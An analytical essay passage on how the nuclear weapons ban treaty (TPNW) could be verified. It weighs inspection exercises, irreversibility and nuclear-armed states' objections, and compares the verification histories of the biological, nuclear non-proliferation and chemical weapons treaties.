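Inspectors in the open sector have to show that a bunker or container does *not* hold a weapon. UNIDIR tested this on 8 March 2023 at a disused Swiss air-defence base near Menzingen (Podvig 2023, *Menzingen Verification Experiment*). The exercise's imaginary treaty required both sides to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Six people played inspectors, six played hosts and six observed.

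The inspectors gave notice by email two days ahead and named the site only on the morning of the visit. They could pick two buildings on the base. The hosts could cover sensitive objects first, but they had to let the inspectors watch that nobody carried anything out. Inside, the inspectors checked the floor plan for hidden spaces and could select up to three objects for closer examination, by a method that depended on the type of object:

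- they looked inside open or harmless containers, or read the markings;
- for small closed containers, they counted neutrons and compared the result with the natural background, a method that the United States and Russia had agreed on for their missile inspections;
- for containers that might have shielding, they used an active radiation source;
- for a weapons vault of the kind the United States has in European air bases, they measured the vault and had the hosts show that it was empty.

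The team carried out both kinds of radiation measurement with equipment built to confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. The journal article *Ceci n'est pas une bombe* (2023) reports that the researchers later reproduced the measurements in a laboratory. Podvig concludes that the exercise showed the approach is viable in practice.

That is fair as far as procedure goes. Eighteen people with modest equipment completed an inspection in a day, and nobody had to define or describe a nuclear weapon. The exercise was a weaker test of detection, because the script fixed in advance which bunkers the inspectors would choose, the categories reflected what objects the organisers could find, and the hosts were not trying to hide a bomb. The hosts could also refuse entry to an auxiliary building, in which case the inspectors could only photograph it and leave a joint commission to decide whether to open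 it to a later inspection. This may be enough between two states that both want their treaty to survive. A TPNW inspectorate looking for five missing warheads could not accept it, because the warheads could be moved in the meantime.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has worked on verifying the dismantling of warheads. France and Germany ran its best-known exercise, NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2019, and held another there in 2022. Inspectors from several countries followed a mock warhead through a dismantling plant in a fictional state. They stayed outside the room during the dismantling, but searched it before and after, sealed the containers and scanned what passed through the exits for radioactive material. The organisers judged that the procedures worked and that inspectors could follow the material without learning secrets.

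The closed sector would need seals and exit scanners at its boundary, so the result carries over. But the partnership's approach starts by confirming that the object entering the plant is a real weapon, using attribute measurements behind an information barrier, a step governments do not yet trust. Neither exercise tested the whole closed-sector model, which starts with a declared total and measures withdrawals until the account reaches zero. A state without nuclear weapons could run such a test with civilian plutonium, and the treaty's members would learn more from it than from another study.

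### Checks with a willing state

So far the inspectors have had to assume that a state might cheat, but Philippe and Mian start from a government that has already changed course at home and wants everyone to see what it has done. They point out that independent researchers have already identified most facilities in existing weapons programmes and that commercial satellites photograph the ground daily, so much of the closing and demolition would be visible to outsiders.

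They give examples of such display. France invited foreign experts to watch it take apart the plants that had made its fissile material, and Ukraine blew up missile silos in front of the press. They also recommend that each disarming state adopt a "Rotblat clause", named after the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who proposed in 1993 that citizens have a legal right and duty to report suspicious nuclear work. A technician who knew of a hidden store could then report it without going to prison.

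Ritchie (2022) argues in *Constructing verification*, a chapter in the same UNIDIR volume, that treating verification as purely technical brings in the assumption that the disarming state is an adversary and its weapons are precious. This makes disarmament look less feasible than it is. He would rather base verification on consultation and joint problem-solving, supported by technical procedures. In another chapter, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces most nuclear secrets to Cold War rivalry and thinks they would be irrelevant under the TPNW, though some would still need protection.

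The best reason to believe Philippe and Mian is that joining the treaty is voluntary. A government that wants to keep its nuclear weapons can stay outside without legal penalty, as all nine nuclear-armed states do. It would be odd for a government to join, publicly give up deterrence, accept inspectors and risk exposure just to keep a handful of warheads it could no longer admit to having.

The historical record is more mixed. Kazakhstan, which Togzhan Kassenova describes in the same volume, removed its weapons-grade material and worked openly with the IAEA, Russia and the United States, but the Soviet Union, not Kazakhstan, had run the weapons programme there. France closed its production plants but kept its arsenal. Philippe and Mian themselves say that none of the steps taken by the five nuclear-weapon states fundamentally changed the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies.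 South Africa became an exemplary partner, but only after keeping quiet about its former bombs for nearly two years as an NPT member. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 after the IAEA's samples contradicted its own declaration of plutonium.

Inspectors who arrive in the first month cannot tell whether the state is complying, so they have to check as if it might cheat.

Cooperation matters most where measurement is weakest, because it gives inspectors access to logbooks, retired engineers and explanations for material that went missing decades ago. But it can't account for everything. Britain and the United States had every reason to get their own accounting right and were still off by hundreds of kilograms or more, so even an honest and eager state would end up with a gap. If members have not agreed beforehand how to handle such a gap, they will have to either accuse an innocent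 government or accept the discrepancy, and the next government to join will remember what they did.

Even when a state is willing to disarm, verification also matters to states outside the treaty. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, argues that no state will commit to deep cuts and eventual elimination without enough confidence that the others are doing the same and have not cheated. His argument applies to several states disarming at once, and matters less for a state that disarms alone. But if Pakistan disarmed first, India might still want more than Pakistan's word before following.

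Tamara Patton and Podvig have proposed a form of cooperation called demonstrative verification, which would partly address this. A state proves its compliance to an international audience through steps it takes on its own. Under the conditions in Podvig's list of projects, the state follows a detailed protocol, relies on open data instead of intelligence estimates, and possibly invites independent observers. The protocol matters most because outsiders can notice what a state leaves out if it has said beforehand what it will show and when.

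### If a later government cheats

If a different government wants the bomb back fifteen years after the inspectors have finished and the members are satisfied, its options will depend largely on what is left.

If the previous government hid warheads or fissile material, the new one might have a few weapons within months. Warheads deteriorate without maintenance, because many contain tritium, half of which decays in about twelve years, and their explosives and electronics age. Enriched uranium, however, would still be usable after a century. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss a hidden stock, because storing it requires no factory, no fuel and hardly any staff. People who know about it offer the best chance of finding it, but a government planning to rearm would repeal any Rotblat clause early on. The authority should therefore collect testimony and copies of records while the first government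 is still cooperating, and store them abroad.

If nothing is hidden, a government that wants its arsenal back has to rebuild it. In *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), of the London verification group VERTIC, describe how inspections make rebuilding slower and more expensive. The government cannot use its known plants without inspectors noticing, so it has to build secret ones and buy equipment through illicit networks. If someone discovers the work early, the country is exposed while it is still months or years from a weapon. They want long-term inspections to concentrate on the parts of the nuclear industry that the disarmament plan changed least, since a government could rebuild fastest with those.

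In some countries that shortest way is through civilian plutonium already under safeguards. Podvig and Snyder list 116 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium in Britain, all under safeguards, beside about 3 tonnes in or available for weapons. An inspector might spend years resolving a doubt over 90 kg while more than a thousand times as much sat in a civilian store. Civilian plutonium's quality makes it less convenient for bombs, but still usable. Inspectors would notice if material left the store but could not stop it, and any response would have to come from other governments or from the UN Security Council, where Britain has a veto.

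### What "irreversible" can mean

Since no elimination plan can make rebuilding impossible, members need a way to judge how irreversible a state's disarmament is. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, follows an earlier VERTIC study in treating irreversibility as a scale. It runs from a state that has taken its warheads apart but kept the components and the plants to one that has abandoned every means of making more. The TPNW is near the most irreversible end because it covers facilities as well as weapons.

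Muti and colleagues measure irreversibility by the time and resources a state would need to undo a step. Mixing highly enriched uranium with natural uranium to make reactor fuel, or shipping it abroad, is harder to undo than storing it under seal. They also look at the programme as a whole. Sealed storage is a weak measure by itself, but combined with dismantling centrifuges and closing the workshops that turn uranium into metal, it could make disarmament highly irreversible. The state would have to reverse all three steps, and each attempt would give inspectors another chance to detect it.

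Ritchie focuses more on people and organisations. In his account, a nuclear weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding it, training recruits, refurbishing warheads and persuading politicians that the work is worthwhile. If that stops for long enough, the skills that nobody wrote down fade and the complex becomes hard to rebuild. He distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intent to do so, and thinks lasting disarmament has to address both.

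Members could turn this into a rule that inspectors can apply. For each route back to a weapon, the plan would include estimates of how long the state would need and how long inspectors would need to notice. The programme would count as irreversibly eliminated if, on every route, inspectors would notice early enough for other governments to react before the state had a weapon. A sealed store of weapons-grade uranium metal would fail, since a state could break the seals and have a bomb in weeks or months. The same uranium, diluted to reactor grade, might pass if the country had no enrichment plant but fail if it had a large one.

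The rule would cause an argument over civilian industry. The TPNW preserves each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so the other members probably could not make Britain give up its civilian plutonium or France close its enrichment plants. Ritchie notes that a state with a mature nuclear industry, or with reactors for submarines, will always be better placed to rearm than one without, and that the scale would have to cover such facilities to reach its true maximum. A joining state could offer to convert or export its civilian nuclear material as part of its plan. If it did not, its disarmament would be as irreversible as the treaty could make it, but it could still return to nuclear weapons faster than South Africa could.

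## The nuclear-armed states' objections, tested

Several governments that reject the TPNW say that it cannot be verified, but their own statements suggest that this is not their main reason. If it were, the treaty's verification gaps would have kept out the states it most needs as members, and filling those gaps might bring them in.

### The statements since 2017

The United States, the United Kingdom and France rejected the treaty on the day the conference adopted it. JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017) quotes their joint statement that joining is "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence", which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The UK government's *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, published a day later, adds that the treaty could weaken the NPT and that disarmament should proceed step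 by step and by consensus. NATO objected in September 2017 that the ban would not engage any state with nuclear weapons and disregarded the threat from North Korea.

In October 2018 Russia and China joined the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council (together the P5, which are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states) in the UK government's *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The statement is probably the best guide to China's objections. The five said that the TPNW contradicts the NPT, ignores regional security problems, will not eliminate "a single weapon" and falls short of the highest standards of non-proliferation.

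Britain's 2017 statement, NATO's first statement and the joint text do not object that disarmament under the treaty would go unverified. The Netherlands raised that objection when it voted against the treaty, and by 2020 others had taken it up. In an October 2020 letter, the United States told states that had ratified the treaty that it "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). It also told them that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to the Times of Israel's *US urges countries to withdraw from UN nuclear ban treaty*. That December NATO complained that the treaty "lacks any rigorous or clear mechanisms for verification". A list of reasons does not show which mattered most, but a reason that three formal statements omit is unlikely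 to have been decisive.

Russia restated its position in October 2026. Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee that a "shortcut" to zero nuclear weapons was counterproductive, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Russia outlines its approach to nuclear disarmament*. The Russian broadcaster Vesti quotes him as calling attempts to set disarmament deadlines unrealistic, which would rule out the TPNW's ten-year limit. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 44 states opposed to the treaty in 2025, three-quarters of them in Europe.

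### The Dutch vote

The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, so it had a chance to obtain the clauses it wanted. Dutch News' *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016) reports that it had abstained when a UN committee voted to open the negotiations, although its parliament had called for a yes vote. The United States had asked every NATO member to vote no, according to NL Times' *Netherlands didn't vote on UN talks over international nuclear weapons ban* (2016). The Dutch government (2016) explained that a ban should be verifiable and comprehensive and must not detract from the NPT.

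On 7 July 2017 the Dutch delegate praised the conference for drawing attention to disarmament but voted against the treaty. Her government argued that Article 1 conflicts with the country's duties as a NATO member, that the treaty is "in essence, not verifiable", that its safeguards standard is too low, and that it competes with the NPT. The Dutch had tried to reconcile the ban with NATO membership through a "temporality clause", apparently meant to postpone the duties that conflict with the alliance, but most delegations rejected it.

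A full verification article would almost certainly not have changed this vote. The Netherlands hosts American nuclear weapons, which Article 1(g) forbids, and the delegate recalled ruling out any text incompatible with NATO obligations. As an observer at the members' 2022 meeting, the Dutch government said that its rejected suggestions might have made the treaty acceptable to other allies too. In an October 2023 letter to ICAN, the Foreign Ministry said it could not join the treaty "in its current form" because NATO is a nuclear alliance, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The Dutch cared about verification, but they would also have needed an exemption from the ban.

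### "Not verifiable"

The UK government went further than the Dutch in a later speech, saying that the treaty "lacks any concrete provisions for verifying compliance". This is too strong, because Article 3 requires IAEA safeguards and Article 4 requires a verifying authority. *Setting the record straight* (Nystuen, Egeland and Hugo, 2018), a reply to the treaty's critics funded by New Zealand, points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions.

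NATO's complaint that the treaty lacks "rigorous or clear mechanisms" for verification is more accurate, because Article 4 leaves the verifying authority, its methods and the standard of proof to later decisions, and the complaint is valid for warheads.

The American charge that the TPNW turns back the clock is harder to defend. No earlier treaty verified the elimination of a nuclear arsenal, and the NPT's disarmament article, which the nuclear-weapon states prefer, provides for no inspections. The charge could hold only if the TPNW weakened existing safeguards.

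The Dutch delegate also said that the text left too little flexibility for future developments in verification. This objection is odd because the text leaves almost every question of method to later meetings. Her objection that the treaty does not encourage members to take part in verification work elsewhere was stronger.

### Article 3 and the additional protocol

The Dutch were right that Article 3 sets too low a standard. It does not require the additional protocol, which the IAEA needs to rule out undeclared nuclear activities. Britain calls the protocol the "gold standard", and France told the UN in 2017 that it was the international standard for verification. Nystuen and colleagues quote Christopher Ford, then a senior official on the US National Security Council, who found it "appalling" that the negotiators had not adopted it.

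But the NPT does not require the protocol either. It leaves the content of each safeguards agreement to the state and the IAEA. In 2009 the Security Council called on all states to adopt the protocol, but the call was not binding. A year later the NPT's members agreed that concluding a protocol was "the sovereign decision of any State". Nystuen and colleagues note that the governments that refused a universal requirement in 2017 had long refused it under the NPT too.

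The TPNW is stricter than the NPT on one point. A state that has an additional protocol when it joins the TPNW must keep it, whereas an NPT member can apparently give one up without breaching the NPT. At the time of the study, 132 states had a protocol in force and would come under this rule if they joined the TPNW.

But if Tonga, which has no protocol, brought one into force in 2028 and dropped it in 2030, Article 3 would probably not stop it. The article lets members adopt further instruments but does not oblige them to keep them.

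France made a more serious accusation in October 2017, claiming that a state could leave the NPT and use the new treaty to display a commitment to disarmament "without verification". That is wrong, because a TPNW member needs comprehensive safeguards whether or not it belongs to the NPT. A member of both treaties that wanted a bomb would have to leave both, and the TPNW requires twelve months' notice, compared with three for the NPT. However, the standard IAEA agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a state that left could stall over the new agreement inspectors would need. It would be in breach of the TPNW while it stalled.

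Other critics say the treaty discriminates because only states that had nuclear weapons after July 2017 must accept checks for undeclared activity. Nystuen and colleagues reply that these states have more material and knowledge to hide, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires more frequent inspections of states with more capacity. Requiring a protocol of all parties would have addressed both this objection and the Dutch one.

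John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, objected that safeguards start too late for a nuclear-armed member. The defence is that Article 4(3) sets only the latest permitted date, so members can demand an earlier one in the elimination plan. This is a good answer if members actually make that demand.

The negotiators therefore missed an opportunity to strengthen safeguards but did not weaken them. Nystuen and colleagues largely accept this, since they say anyone who wants a world without nuclear weapons should aim to make the protocol, or something equivalent, mandatory.

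### Does it compete with the NPT?

Nearly every official statement against the treaty includes the claim that it harms the NPT. The Dutch delegate argued that the text "places the treaty above the NPT" and sets up a parallel series of review meetings. She was probably referring to Article 18, under which the TPNW does not affect members' duties under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty".

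That condition would put the NPT in second place only if the two treaties imposed incompatible obligations. No NPT article obliges a state to have nuclear weapons, host them or rely on them, so a state without nuclear weapons can obey both treaties. The condition matters much more for alliance commitments, and it is a real problem for the Netherlands because of its commitments to NATO.

Russia argued in 2017 that a ban was conceivable at "a final stage" of disarmament but premature before then. Nystuen and colleagues answer that nothing in the NPT sets such an order. They add that states banned chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions before eliminating them.

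The treaty's supporters say that it complements the NPT. Sergio Duarte, a former UN disarmament chief, called it in one sense an "offspring" of the NPT in *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2017). In the United Nations transcript of the members' 2025 meeting, Austria calls the opposing charge always "politically motivated", and ICAN calls it disingenuous. But a politically motivated charge can still be correct, so members' conduct is better evidence.

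No state is known to have left the NPT since joining the TPNW. The Ban Monitor finds that talk of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, all of them outside the TPNW and under American protection. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2026 that more and more countries believe only nuclear weapons can protect them from attack, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Továbbra sem látszik esély arra, hogy hatályba lépjen az Átfogó Atomcsend Szerződés* (2026). These pressures threaten the NPT more directly than the TPNW does, because TPNW members have repeated their promise not to build nuclear weapons.

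The political version of the objection is stronger. *A Comparison of National Reviews* (Onderco and Farrés Jiménez, 2021) examined how seven European countries assessed the treaty. The Swedish review raised the concern that Sweden would lose its role as a go-between in disarmament talks if it joined. A House of Lords committee thought the treaty might not undermine the NPT but could widen the split between states with and without nuclear weapons, and it asked the British government to "adopt a less aggressive tone". The division is real, but the states that boycott the treaty's meetings contribute to it too. Small foreign ministries also have to staff two sets of meetings, as the Dutch warned.

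### The security argument

Article 1 says "never under any circumstances" and makes no exception for a country that faces a nuclear-armed enemy. The nuclear-armed states object to this more consistently than to anything else. Pakistan told the UN in 2017 that the initiative ignored "fundamental security considerations", so the objection is not limited to NATO and Russia.

The objection describes the treaty accurately, and the omission was deliberate. Whether the omission is a fault depends on whether deterrence works and on the risk to everyone else if it fails. Deterrence may explain seventy years without a war between the major powers, but so may alliances, trade and luck, and there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare against. Austria led work for the 2025 meeting on the members' own security concerns. They count other countries' arsenals among the dangers they face because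 fallout and famine from a nuclear war would cross their borders.

The argument is also hard to confine to nine countries. If Britain needs its own warheads because the future is unpredictable, a government in Warsaw or Seoul can say the same. NATO answers that allies can rely on American protection, and this has worked for decades. That answer becomes less convincing whenever an ally doubts the protection, which may partly explain the debates that the Ban Monitor describes.

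NATO's complaint about North Korea is fair in a narrow sense, because the treaty has no way to compel a state that refuses to join. The NPT did not stop North Korea either. Better drafting could not have settled this dispute, because the parties disagree about whether anyone should have nuclear weapons.

### Pressure on democracies

NATO warned in a 2020 statement that the world would not be safer if states that challenge the international order had nuclear weapons and NATO did not. This warning reflects a worry that a ban without enforcement mainly puts pressure on countries with free elections and a free press.

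The treaty's text is even-handed. Article 1 sets the same prohibitions for every member, and Article 12 obliges members to encourage all states outside the treaty to join. The pressure to join is less even in practice, because campaigners work through parliaments, newspapers and pension funds. The Dutch parliament's intervention in 2016 is an example, and it is hard to imagine an equivalent in Moscow or Pyongyang. Of the 33 umbrella states in the Ban Monitor's count, 32 are aligned with the United States and one, Belarus, with Russia.

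So far there is little sign that the treaty has weakened any democracy's defences. All the NATO host states still have their American nuclear weapons, and in March 2026 France announced that it would increase its arsenal. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded theirs in 2025. This is only limited comfort to the treaty's supporters, because it also means that stigma has not yet changed policy in the states it was most likely to influence.

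The model convention that ICAN once promoted could have removed the imbalance. According to Nystuen and colleagues, it would have required every nuclear-armed state to ratify before it entered into force, so none would have had to disarm alone. But any one of them could have blocked the treaty for everyone by refusing to ratify.

### Binding no one who has the weapons

The nuclear-armed states are right that the treaty does not bind them and has not eliminated any weapons. The Ban Monitor found that the number of warheads worldwide fell by 144 in 2025, entirely because Russia and the United States dismantled retired ones.

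A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and the NPT has never bound India, Israel or Pakistan. The nuclear-armed states are more concerned about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The three Western nuclear-weapon states, NATO and the P5 have all denied that the TPNW contributes to such rules. Repeating this denial has a legal purpose, because a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can usually claim exemption from it.

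For now the nuclear-armed states have little to fear from customary law. Onderco and Farrés Jiménez conclude that the ban is not part of it, though it could help custom develop. With nine states keeping nuclear weapons and 33 more relying on them, there is hardly a general practice of doing without them. But the 2020 letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty is irrelevant, because a government that expected no effect would have had little reason to ask other countries to withdraw.

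### What better clauses would have answered

The table compares the objections with a version of the treaty that had a named verifier, inspection rights, a standard of proof and a compulsory additional protocol.

| Objection | Wording it rests on | How far it holds | Would that version have answered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Art. 3 and 4 | Right on warheads, wrong on civilian nuclear material | Yes, if the methods worked |
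| No duty to adopt the additional protocol | Art. 3 | Correct, but the NPT has no such duty either | Yes |
| Competes with the NPT | Art. 8 and 18 | Weak in law, stronger in politics | Only the part about safeguards |
| Presses on democracies only | Art. 1(e), 1(g) and 12 | Right about where pressure falls; little harm so far | No, unless all had to disarm together |
| Ignores security | "Never under any circumstances", Art. 1 | True; whether it is a fault depends on deterrence | No |
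| Binds no one with the weapons | Art. 15, which let 50 ratifications bring it into force | True | No |

Of the two objections that such a treaty would have answered, one was easier to meet than the other. Negotiators could have required the additional protocol in a few lines, without any knowledge of warheads, because the IAEA already applies it in most countries. Writing rules for inspecting warheads would have taken years and required help from states that stayed away from the negotiations.

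### Would they have joined a treaty with full verification?

In October 2016 the UN committee voted only on whether to open talks, so the nuclear-armed states had no verification text to object to. The United States and Russia were among the 38 states that voted no. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour, but none of them joined the talks. A government mainly worried about weak verification would have had good reason to attend and ask for stronger provisions.

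The response to earlier proposals was similar. The model convention provided for an inspectorate, but four of the five nuclear-weapon states still opposed talks on it. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea voted for such talks in 2007. Those votes are the best evidence that some of the nine might join a fully verified treaty, but they required little of the states that cast them. China has since signed the 2018 statement and expanded its arsenal.

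The test-ban treaty is a closer test, because it requires much less of its members and has one of the most elaborate verification systems of any arms treaty. Britain and France have ratified it, but the United States has not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume in October 2025. Lavrov complained that Washington had never made clear whether this meant full explosions, and his deputy Sergei Ryabkov promised in April 2026 that Russia would answer any American test, according to TASS's *Threat in nonproliferation, potential response to nuclear tests*.

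Nystuen and colleagues point out that some nuclear-armed states long resisted a test ban, arguing that nobody could verify it, yet the system the treaty eventually adopted built on techniques that were decades old. The technical objection lost its force once opinion about testing had changed. From this they conclude that states which value nuclear weapons will find almost no verification system good enough. That is too sweeping as a general rule, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in their missile treaties, and all five nuclear-weapon states joined the heavily verified Chemical Weapons Convention. But in those cases the states already wanted the limits for other reasons, and good inspections made it safe to accept them.

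Governments accept even a ban without inspections when they no longer want the weapon. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, the UK praised the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, for outlawing weapons "repugnant to human conscience". In the same speech it criticised the TPNW for ignoring the technical challenges of disarmament.

Verified limits on nuclear weapons have been shrinking. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026. The president of the General Assembly said its expiry left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents declared that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A day later Ryabkov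 said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among the three countries, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

So it is very unlikely that any of the nine nuclear-armed states would have joined a fully verified ban in 2017, or would join one now. The thin verification clauses may have lost the treaty support among European states without nuclear weapons of their own. Onderco and Farrés Jiménez found dissatisfaction with verification in every national review that discussed it, though the reasons varied. Sweden and Switzerland, which wanted an IAEA additional protocol to be compulsory, have not joined. Members could still adopt that requirement for themselves through a protocol under Article 8, without waiting for a nuclear-armed state to join.

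## How treaties without verification have fared

Both sides in the argument over the TPNW can cite the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It has never had inspectors, yet 189 states belong to it and none admits to having biological weapons. But the Soviet Union, which helped to write it, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other weapons treaties help to explain when a lack of inspectors matters, because their negotiators put the ban and the checks in different orders.

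### Biological weapons: no inspectors since 1975

Until the late 1960s, diplomats in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which looked easier to ban because armies had found them less useful. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union agreed to treat the two separately in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

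Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention had nine months to destroy its stocks or convert them to peaceful use, but did not have to let anyone check that it had done so. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which keep the official copies of the treaty, could each veto an investigation by the Council.

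Soviet leaders took advantage of the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification almost at once. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, and used it to hide work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to send inspectors.

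Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military biological laboratories.

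Inspectors might not have uncovered the whole Soviet programme, since a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, but they would probably have exposed the false claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. When a team under the American biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city in 1992, it mapped where the victims had been on one day in April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. Even a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks, which is much more limited than routine inspection, might have let someone draw that map thirteen years earlier.

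By then the convention's members had begun to look for ways to check each other. BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), a presentation by the convention's secretariat, reports that a group of experts found possible measures "useful to varying degrees" in building confidence. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding agreement. A negotiating text by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send a declaration to a new organisation within 60 days. The text put the number, the organisation and even the word "verification" in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations still dispute.

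By spring 2001 the group's chair had a compromise text with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations at short notice. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and company secrets. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and that year's review conference broke off without agreement. The convention's members did not formally discuss verification again for about 20 years, according to UNIDIR (2023).

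A review conference in 2022 reopened the subject by creating a working group on seven topics, one of them compliance and verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) makes recommendations on all seven, but its main proposal on verification is another working group. The new group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate allegations and a possible permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, which the chair expects in 2032. Unless members called a special conference sooner, they would decide on verification then, 57 years after the ban took effect.

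Even this modest step was in doubt in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the British observer Richard Guthrie, describes the August talks in Geneva. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally binding". China, by contrast, published a policy paper in November 2025 calling for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to CBW Events (2025).

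The Dutch diplomat leading the talks on verification offered a compromise that tied the new group's agenda to the convention's first article. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the agenda would cover banned activities, agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery. By the end of the session, delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the report, but they could still withdraw their agreement to all of it if they failed to agree on the whole.

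In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warns that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The group had only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate ended. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls on biological materials, which are unrelated to inspection, among the most disputed issues. If the talks collapse, verification may therefore fail because of a trade dispute.

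The convention's defenders say it has worked anyway. Guthrie credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent researcher, argued in July 2025 in VERTIC's *Trust & Verify* that the norm must be strong because no state will admit to a programme. The Soviet Union did not admit to its programme either, which weakens his argument. Biological weapons are also hard to control on a battlefield, so armies had reasons to avoid them apart from the ban. The ban may well have made them harder to justify, but without inspectors nobody can say how many programmes it prevented.

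### Nuclear safeguards: two delays, one year and 27

The NPT was also adopted before its safeguards were worked out, but Article III named the IAEA as the inspector and set deadlines. The first members had to begin negotiating safeguards within 180 days and finish within 18 months of starting. The IAEA had already inspected individual reactors for years, under agreements that suppliers of nuclear equipment often required, so it needed only about a year after the NPT entered into force in March 1970 to settle the model safeguards agreement.

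Finland brought the first safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force in early 1972. West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and worried about commercial secrets, signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976, by which time they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do. For the states most able to build a bomb, the terms of inspection were in effect settled before they joined. North Korea, by contrast, joined in 1985 but did not complete its safeguards agreement until 1992.

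The second delay was much more serious. To protect industry, the negotiators of 1970–71 limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared places. Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and had safeguards from 1972. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while scientists elsewhere on the site secretly worked on enriching uranium.

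Only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, did they find several enrichment projects that Iraq had never declared. The IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that it could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and in May 1997 it approved the model additional protocol, which gave inspectors tools for finding hidden work. This was 27 years after the NPT entered into force and six years after the discoveries in Iraq showed the need for such tools.

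Because the protocol is voluntary, it has only partly closed the gap. Iran and Libya had no protocol in force, and both worked on enrichment in secret. An Iranian exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Still, nuclear weapons have spread less under the NPT than many people expected in the 1960s, when President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Inspections helped, but so did American security guarantees and pressure on allies.

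### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests: checks first

The treaty banning chemical weapons stockpiles came two decades after the one on biological weapons because negotiators refused to ban the stockpiles until they had agreed on how to inspect them. In the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections in their own chemical plants to find out which procedures worked without revealing trade secrets. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission spent the next four years recruiting and training inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started work when the treaty entered into force in April 1997 and began inspections within weeks.

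Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors monitored their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Because inspectors were on site, they could tell that the delay came from technical trouble and local opposition to incinerators rather than cheating.

This order delayed a global ban on possessing chemical weapons, and there was still none in the 1980s, when Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. An earlier ban without inspectors would probably not have stopped Iraq, which was already breaking the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using such weapons. Zanders explains that the protocol worked more like a contract than a ban, because many parties kept the right to retaliate in kind and none had to give up its stocks.

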